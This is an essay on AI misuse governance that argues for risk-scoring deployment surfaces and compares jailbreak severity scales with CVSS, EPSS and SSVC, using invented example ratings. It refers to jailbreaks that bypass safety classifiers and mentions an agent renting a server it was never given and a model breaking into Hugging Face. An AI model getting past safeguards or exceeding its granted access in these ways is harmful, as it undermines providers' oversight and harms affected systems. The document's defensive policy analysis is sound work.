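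Frameworks are weakest in covering features that mainly affect how many people try to misuse a model and how often. This may be reasonable for biological weapons, where one success could be catastrophic and the model's ability is a large part of the danger. It is less reasonable for hacking, where the NCSC attributed the autumn's rise in attacks to speed, cost and persistence. A company could follow its framework exactly, find no change in a model's capability, and still make such attacks much cheaper by changing how it sells the model.

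## Should frameworks score deployment surfaces, and how could they do it?

One way to catch such changes is to give each deployment surface a risk score, much as security teams rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The argument has four steps:

1. How much harm people do with a model depends partly on access conditions, meaning who can use it, with which tools and under what limits.
2. A company can change these conditions without training a new model.
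3. A review that starts only when a model becomes more capable will miss such changes.
4. Companies should therefore review access conditions in their own right.

This is an argument for a review, which doesn't have to produce a score. A company could examine a new tool and write down its conclusions in prose. Scoring needs a further reason, such as helping the company decide which product to fix first or letting a regulator compare two companies.

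### Structured access and affordances

Much of the thinking behind this argument goes back to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). AI developers were then debating which models and code to publish. Shevlane proposed that they let people use a model without giving them a copy. Use controls would determine who may use the model and for what. Modification controls would stop users from removing those limits, for instance by retraining the model.

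Developers can also control use from outside the model. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or it could turn away customers who plan to use the model for diagnosis. Shevlane also valued being able to change course. Developers are bad at forecasting a technology's effects, which can change when other technologies appear or when people become more inclined to misuse it. A developer that hosts its model can withdraw a function that turns out to be harmful.

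*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), by Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, defines a system's affordances as the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world. A model with a web browser has more affordances than the same model without one. The paper distinguishes between what a system could do with any possible set of affordances, what it can do with its present ones, and what it could do after using those to obtain more. The last category matters for agents, because a model that can browse and spend money might rent a server that its developer never gave it.

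*Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien and colleagues at IAPS, lists ways to respond when a released model proves dangerous, from restricting particular users or functions to shutting the model down. It advises developers to keep control over access and to plan these responses in advance. A review of access conditions would be of little use if the company had no practical way to reverse a bad decision.

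More recent work extends the argument. Terren (2025) argues in *Beyond Safe Models* that regulators should assess the organisations that deploy AI, including their incentives, readiness to handle problems, accountability and ability to notice new risks. Terren's main examples are biased hiring tools and social media recommendations, which aren't deliberate misuse. The four features also describe the customer more than the provider's product, but they would still help a provider decide which customers can safely have zero data retention. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that companies should report test results both before and after adding safeguards. If a model is sold in several forms, the "after" result can differ between surfaces, so a single figure isn't enough.

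### How far the argument goes

The Fable and Mythos tests are good evidence that access conditions affect what people can get from a model. The evidence that these conditions affect the amount of real harm is weaker, and the clearest case is Grok on X. Companies can change access conditions without changing the model, as Anthropic did twice in about a month when it retrained Fable's biology classifier and relaxed its retention rule.

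Capability reviews under current frameworks can catch a major new feature, but they may overlook a change in price or volume, or any change made shortly after a report.

A company could add access conditions to the review it already does for a new model, so they don't necessarily need a separate one. A separate review is useful mainly when the product changes between model releases, which is also when the existing review is least likely to happen.

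### Objections to scoring

Guru and colleagues found similar risk scores among banned users of Anthropic's chat app, API and coding agents, so the surface may not predict how dangerous an abuser is. Scoring surfaces may still be worthwhile, because a score should also reflect how many abusers each surface attracts, which a study of people already caught can't show. But the finding does count against scores based on intuition. A company that rates its coding agent as riskier than its chat app should check that rating against how often people abuse each one.

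The number of possible products is another problem. Ten features that a company can switch on or off allow 1,024 combinations for every model, and an eleventh doubles that. Features also affect one another. Anthropic says it expects to block exploit development in Fable until it has better ways to limit such work to known good actors, so a better identity check could change what the classifier ought to block.

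Reviewers don't need to examine every combination of features, because companies sell only a few of them. When a product with ten features gains another, reviewers could run eleven checks, one on the new feature alone and ten on its pairings with the existing features. This would miss dangers that arise only when three features are combined, such as a free trial that comes with both powerful tools and zero data retention. Reviewers would also have to assume that API customers can build good scaffolding, whatever tools the company supplies.

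Products change so often that a score could be out of date before anyone reads it. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes the difficulty of measuring Fable's abilities. Results with the classifiers on may not last, since Anthropic can retune them at any time, and a test with them off measures a product the public can't buy. Reviewers can date each score, list the settings tested, and rescore a surface only after a change above an agreed size. This keeps the work manageable, but the published score may not describe the current product.

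A company might also design its products to score well. If a tenfold increase in a usage limit triggered a review, the company could avoid one by raising the limit fivefold twice. Counting all changes since the last review would close that loophole, but the company might still be tempted to pick favourable ratings where the rules leave room for judgement.

Publishing the scores could also help abusers find the surface with the weakest monitoring, though some already know. The developers of the biology platform that Anthropic banned had found a zero-retention service without the help of published scores, and companies advertise zero retention to customers anyway. It would be better to share less obvious weaknesses, such as a bug in one access route, only with regulators until the company has fixed them.

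The most serious objection is that, for catastrophic harms, a score that mixed access conditions with capability could draw attention to harmless models. Offering a model for free doesn't make it dangerous if it lacks the knowledge to help with a biological weapon. This is a good reason to check capability first. Reviewers could score surfaces for weapons risk only if the model might give meaningful help, but skip the capability check for fraud, where many older models are already good enough. This approach still depends on knowing what the model can do, and OpenAI badly underestimated the capabilities of the model that broke into Hugging Face.

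### Scoring jailbreaks

AI companies already have a draft scale for a related problem, judging how urgent a jailbreak is. According to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Since some jailbreaks will always get through, companies need to know which ones to address first. The dispute over Fable showed this need, because Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the reported bypass was.

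The scale that Anthropic proposed when it announced Fable's return has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

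In a more detailed draft, Anthropic turned these criteria into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level from 0 to 4. Assessors rate each criterion and add the ratings to get a provisional level, which they may raise, for instance if no quick fix exists, but never lower. Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however easy it is to use.

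Under this last rule, the other criteria count only if a jailbreak provides enough capability gain, so the scale doesn't simply add up the scores. A surface score could use the same structure for weapons.

Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before that would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same behaviour today would get level 0, because every scanner detects the flaw. A surface's score should likewise fall when a free open-weight model can do the same work, so a provider would need to recheck its scores even if it had changed nothing.

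CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, had proposed a different set of criteria four days before Anthropic's announcement.

| What assessors rate | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the new help is | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| How many people could use it | Discoverability and ease of weaponisation | Diffusion |
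| Whether it works in one answer, a long conversation or an agent's work | No separate criterion | Depth |

CNAS's depth criterion comes closer to rating the product. A jailbreak that works for one answer may be enough to abuse a chat app, but an attacker using a coding agent needs it to keep working for hours. Anthropic's scale can partly reflect this difference under ease of weaponisation, which rises when the model does more of the work. Neither proposal directly rates what the model can access. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same jailbreak has very different consequences in a customer service chatbot and in a model that can change a company's live systems.

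In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks that covers capability gain, scope and ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, is developing a broader system for AI vulnerabilities, including poisoned training data and misbehaving agents.

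### What went wrong with CVSS

Anthropic's and the Forum's proposals both resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. CVSS gave software makers, security teams and regulators a common language, but problems arose when organisations used it to decide which flaws to fix first.

Resilient Cyber argues that a CVSS score describes how bad a flaw could be in theory but leaves out whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they can reach the affected computer and how much that computer matters to its owner. The newsletter cites research in which picking flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking at random. Organisations can add their own context to a score, but most don't.

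Two newer systems are meant to fill the gaps. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. With its third version, organisations could cover the same risk with one-eighth of the repair work that a CVSS-based strategy required. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a series of questions that lead to a decision. The US government's cybersecurity agency has adopted SSVC in place of repair deadlines based on CVSS.

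Unlike most users of CVSS, an AI provider runs the product it would be scoring. For each surface, it knows the number of users, the available tools and the number of accounts it has banned. So it could base a surface's score partly on recorded abuse, as EPSS does for software flaws. It would have less evidence for surfaces with zero data retention.

Some newer tests of AI safeguards take a simpler approach and measure in units that people understand. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably for chemical, biological or hacking tasks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. By contrast, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines five evaluations into an index of how well models refuse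 harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The index is useful for choosing a model, but it is hard to tell how a few more points would affect the number of successful attacks. Testers could run FAR.AI's kind of test on one model through its chat app, API and coding agent, and publish a dollar figure for each. Those figures would show how hard the safeguards are to beat, but not how many people will try.

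### One model on five surfaces

Suppose a company offers one fixed model through five surfaces and rates each surface from 1 to 5 on six access conditions, with 5 the most worrying. The ratings in this example are invented.

| Surface | Reach | Volume | Power to act | Modifiability | Poor visibility | Hard to withdraw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free chat | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
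| API with logs | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| API with zero retention | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Coding agent | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 17 |
| Fine-tuning endpoint | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 20 |

The free chat app has the most users but low usage limits and no tools. The zero-retention API is open only to approved customers, but their contracts make the API hard to withdraw, and the company can't review what they did with it. The coding agent can run commands, though it leaves a long record of them. Withdrawing the fine-tuning endpoint means more than refusing new jobs, because customers may have built products on models they have already tuned.

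By total, the company should worry most about fine-tuning and zero retention. But the six conditions don't matter equally for every harm. Mass fraud needs reach and volume, an attack on a company's network needs the power to act, and someone seeking help with a biological weapon may need only a model that doesn't refuse and a provider that doesn't notice. The company can give each condition a weight for each harm and calculate

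**score = (weight₁ × rating₁ + … + weight₆ × rating₆) ÷ 10**

where the six weights add up to 10. Again, the weights are invented.

| Harm | Reach | Volume | Power to act | Modifiability | Poor visibility | Hard to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass fraud | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Network attack | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Biological weapons | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The ranking now changes with the harm:

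| Surface | Mass fraud | Network attack | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free chat | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| API with logs | **3.7** | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| API with zero retention | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Coding agent | 3.2 | **3.7** | 1.9 |
| Fine-tuning endpoint | 3.1 | 2.8 | **4.0** |

The zero-retention API ties for the highest total but isn't the riskiest surface for any of the three harms. A company whose main problem was fraud would do better to start with the ordinary API, which ranks third by total.

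Small changes in judgement can also reverse the ranking. The zero-retention API gets 1 for reach because few customers qualify. If one of them resells access to thousands of strangers, a rating of 2 might be fairer, and that would raise its fraud score from 3.5 to 3.8, just above the ordinary API's. The biological weapons column applies only if the model knows enough biology to be dangerous, so the company should leave it blank for a weak model.

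### Why the total misleads

Adding ratings together lets low ones offset a high one. A surface rated 5 for modifiability and 1 on each of the other five dimensions totals 10, while a surface rated 2 on all six totals 12. The sum makes the second look riskier, even though the first may let a customer train away the model's refusals.

The points may also stand for very different amounts. Moving from 3 to 4 for reach might mean ten times as many users, while moving from 3 to 4 for visibility might mean keeping logs for a week less. Adding would make sense if every point multiplied harm by the same number k, because

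k^(a + b) = k^a × k^b

and the sum of the ratings would then represent a product, as in the four-factor formula. But if k were 10, the two-point gap between the API with zero retention and the API with logs would mean 100 times as much harm. Nobody could defend that from ratings like these.

The jailbreak score in *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a guide from the AI bug bounty programme 0DIN, has the same weakness. It is a weighted sum of how many companies' products a technique affects (25%), how many models it affects (15%), how many subjects it can be adapted to (30%) and the fidelity of its results (30%). In 0DIN's worked example, a technique that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, transfers to two of three subjects and has 80% fidelity scores 6.95 out of 10. A technique that works perfectly on every model but can't be adapted to another subject would score 7.0, almost the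 same as the broader but less reliable one. The formula has no term for how much damage the answers could do, so the narrower technique would score 7.0 whether its subject was insults or nerve gas.

A score can also omit the condition that matters most. None of the six conditions in the example covers whether the product shows its results to an audience, and the harm on X depended heavily on its doing so. A reviewer who used the table to score Grok in December 2025 might have rated it much like any other free chat app.

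The company can reduce these problems by keeping the ratings separate and attaching rules to them, as SSVC does. It could require a review of any surface that scores at least 4 for modifiability, 5 for power to act, or at least 4 for both volume and poor visibility. In the example, these rules would flag the fine-tuning endpoint, the coding agent and the zero-retention API, and the reason for each flag would suggest a remedy. They would not flag the fraud-prone ordinary API, so the company would need another rule for volume alone.

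### Alternatives to a score

The simplest alternative is a list of changes that always trigger a review. It might include opening fine-tuning, adding a tool that acts outside the provider's systems, dropping an identity check, shortening data retention and raising the limit on an account's total volume tenfold. A company could add such a list to the example framework that METR (2025) published for a hypothetical developer, which is based mainly on the EU code and free for anyone to adapt.

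The company should measure increases in volume from the last review. Doubling a limit four times raises it 16-fold, which would trigger a review at the fourth doubling, whereas a rule that looked at each change separately would never trigger one. A list of triggers needs no weights and leaves less room for argument than asking whether a change is "significant". Its weakness is that somebody has to think of each danger in advance. X's photo-editing feature would have triggered a review only if the list had included publishing results to other users.

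A company could also write a safety case for each surface, meaning an argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. This deals better with combinations of features than a score does, because the company has to explain how the safeguards work together. Suppose the case for an API with logs is that an attacker needs several days to find a jailbreak and investigators will notice in time. That argument won't work for an API with zero retention, so the company would have to replace the logs with another safeguard or limit what those customers can do.

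Five surfaces and three harms would require up to 15 such arguments, though many could share evidence. That is too much work for every price change but reasonable for a model that has reached a dangerous capability threshold. The people writing these arguments would work for the company that wants to launch the product, so an outside reviewer should check the case.

Shared incident data would show what people do with the products, which neither a list nor a safety case can. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. CNAS wants the US government to go further and set up a permanent process for receiving jailbreak reports, reproducing the jailbreaks and testing them on other companies' models. Outside researchers currently depend heavily on each company's goodwill. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies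 listen to researchers but dispute the severity of their findings, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies before release, so less well-connected researchers probably fare no better.

If incident reports also gave abuse rates for each surface, readers could compare products and companies. But the reports would arrive after the harm, and it isn't acceptable to wait for a biological attack in order to learn from it.

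A list of triggers is the best place to start, because a company could adopt one immediately without deciding how many points to give a coding agent. It could add safety cases for its most capable models. A numerical score should wait for better incident data, which could replace invented weights with measured ones. Even then, the score should rank surfaces for one kind of harm at a time.

Someone also has to maintain whatever system companies adopt. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale run by the companies it rates will struggle to win trust, and suggests that OWASP or a similar body run it instead. Its author helped found OWASP's scoring project, but the concern is fair. Structured access raised a similar worry, that it would give developers too much power. Shevlane replied that developers could hand decisions about access to others, or that governments could regulate developers. A regulator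 could likewise set the list of triggers and let the company carry out the reviews.
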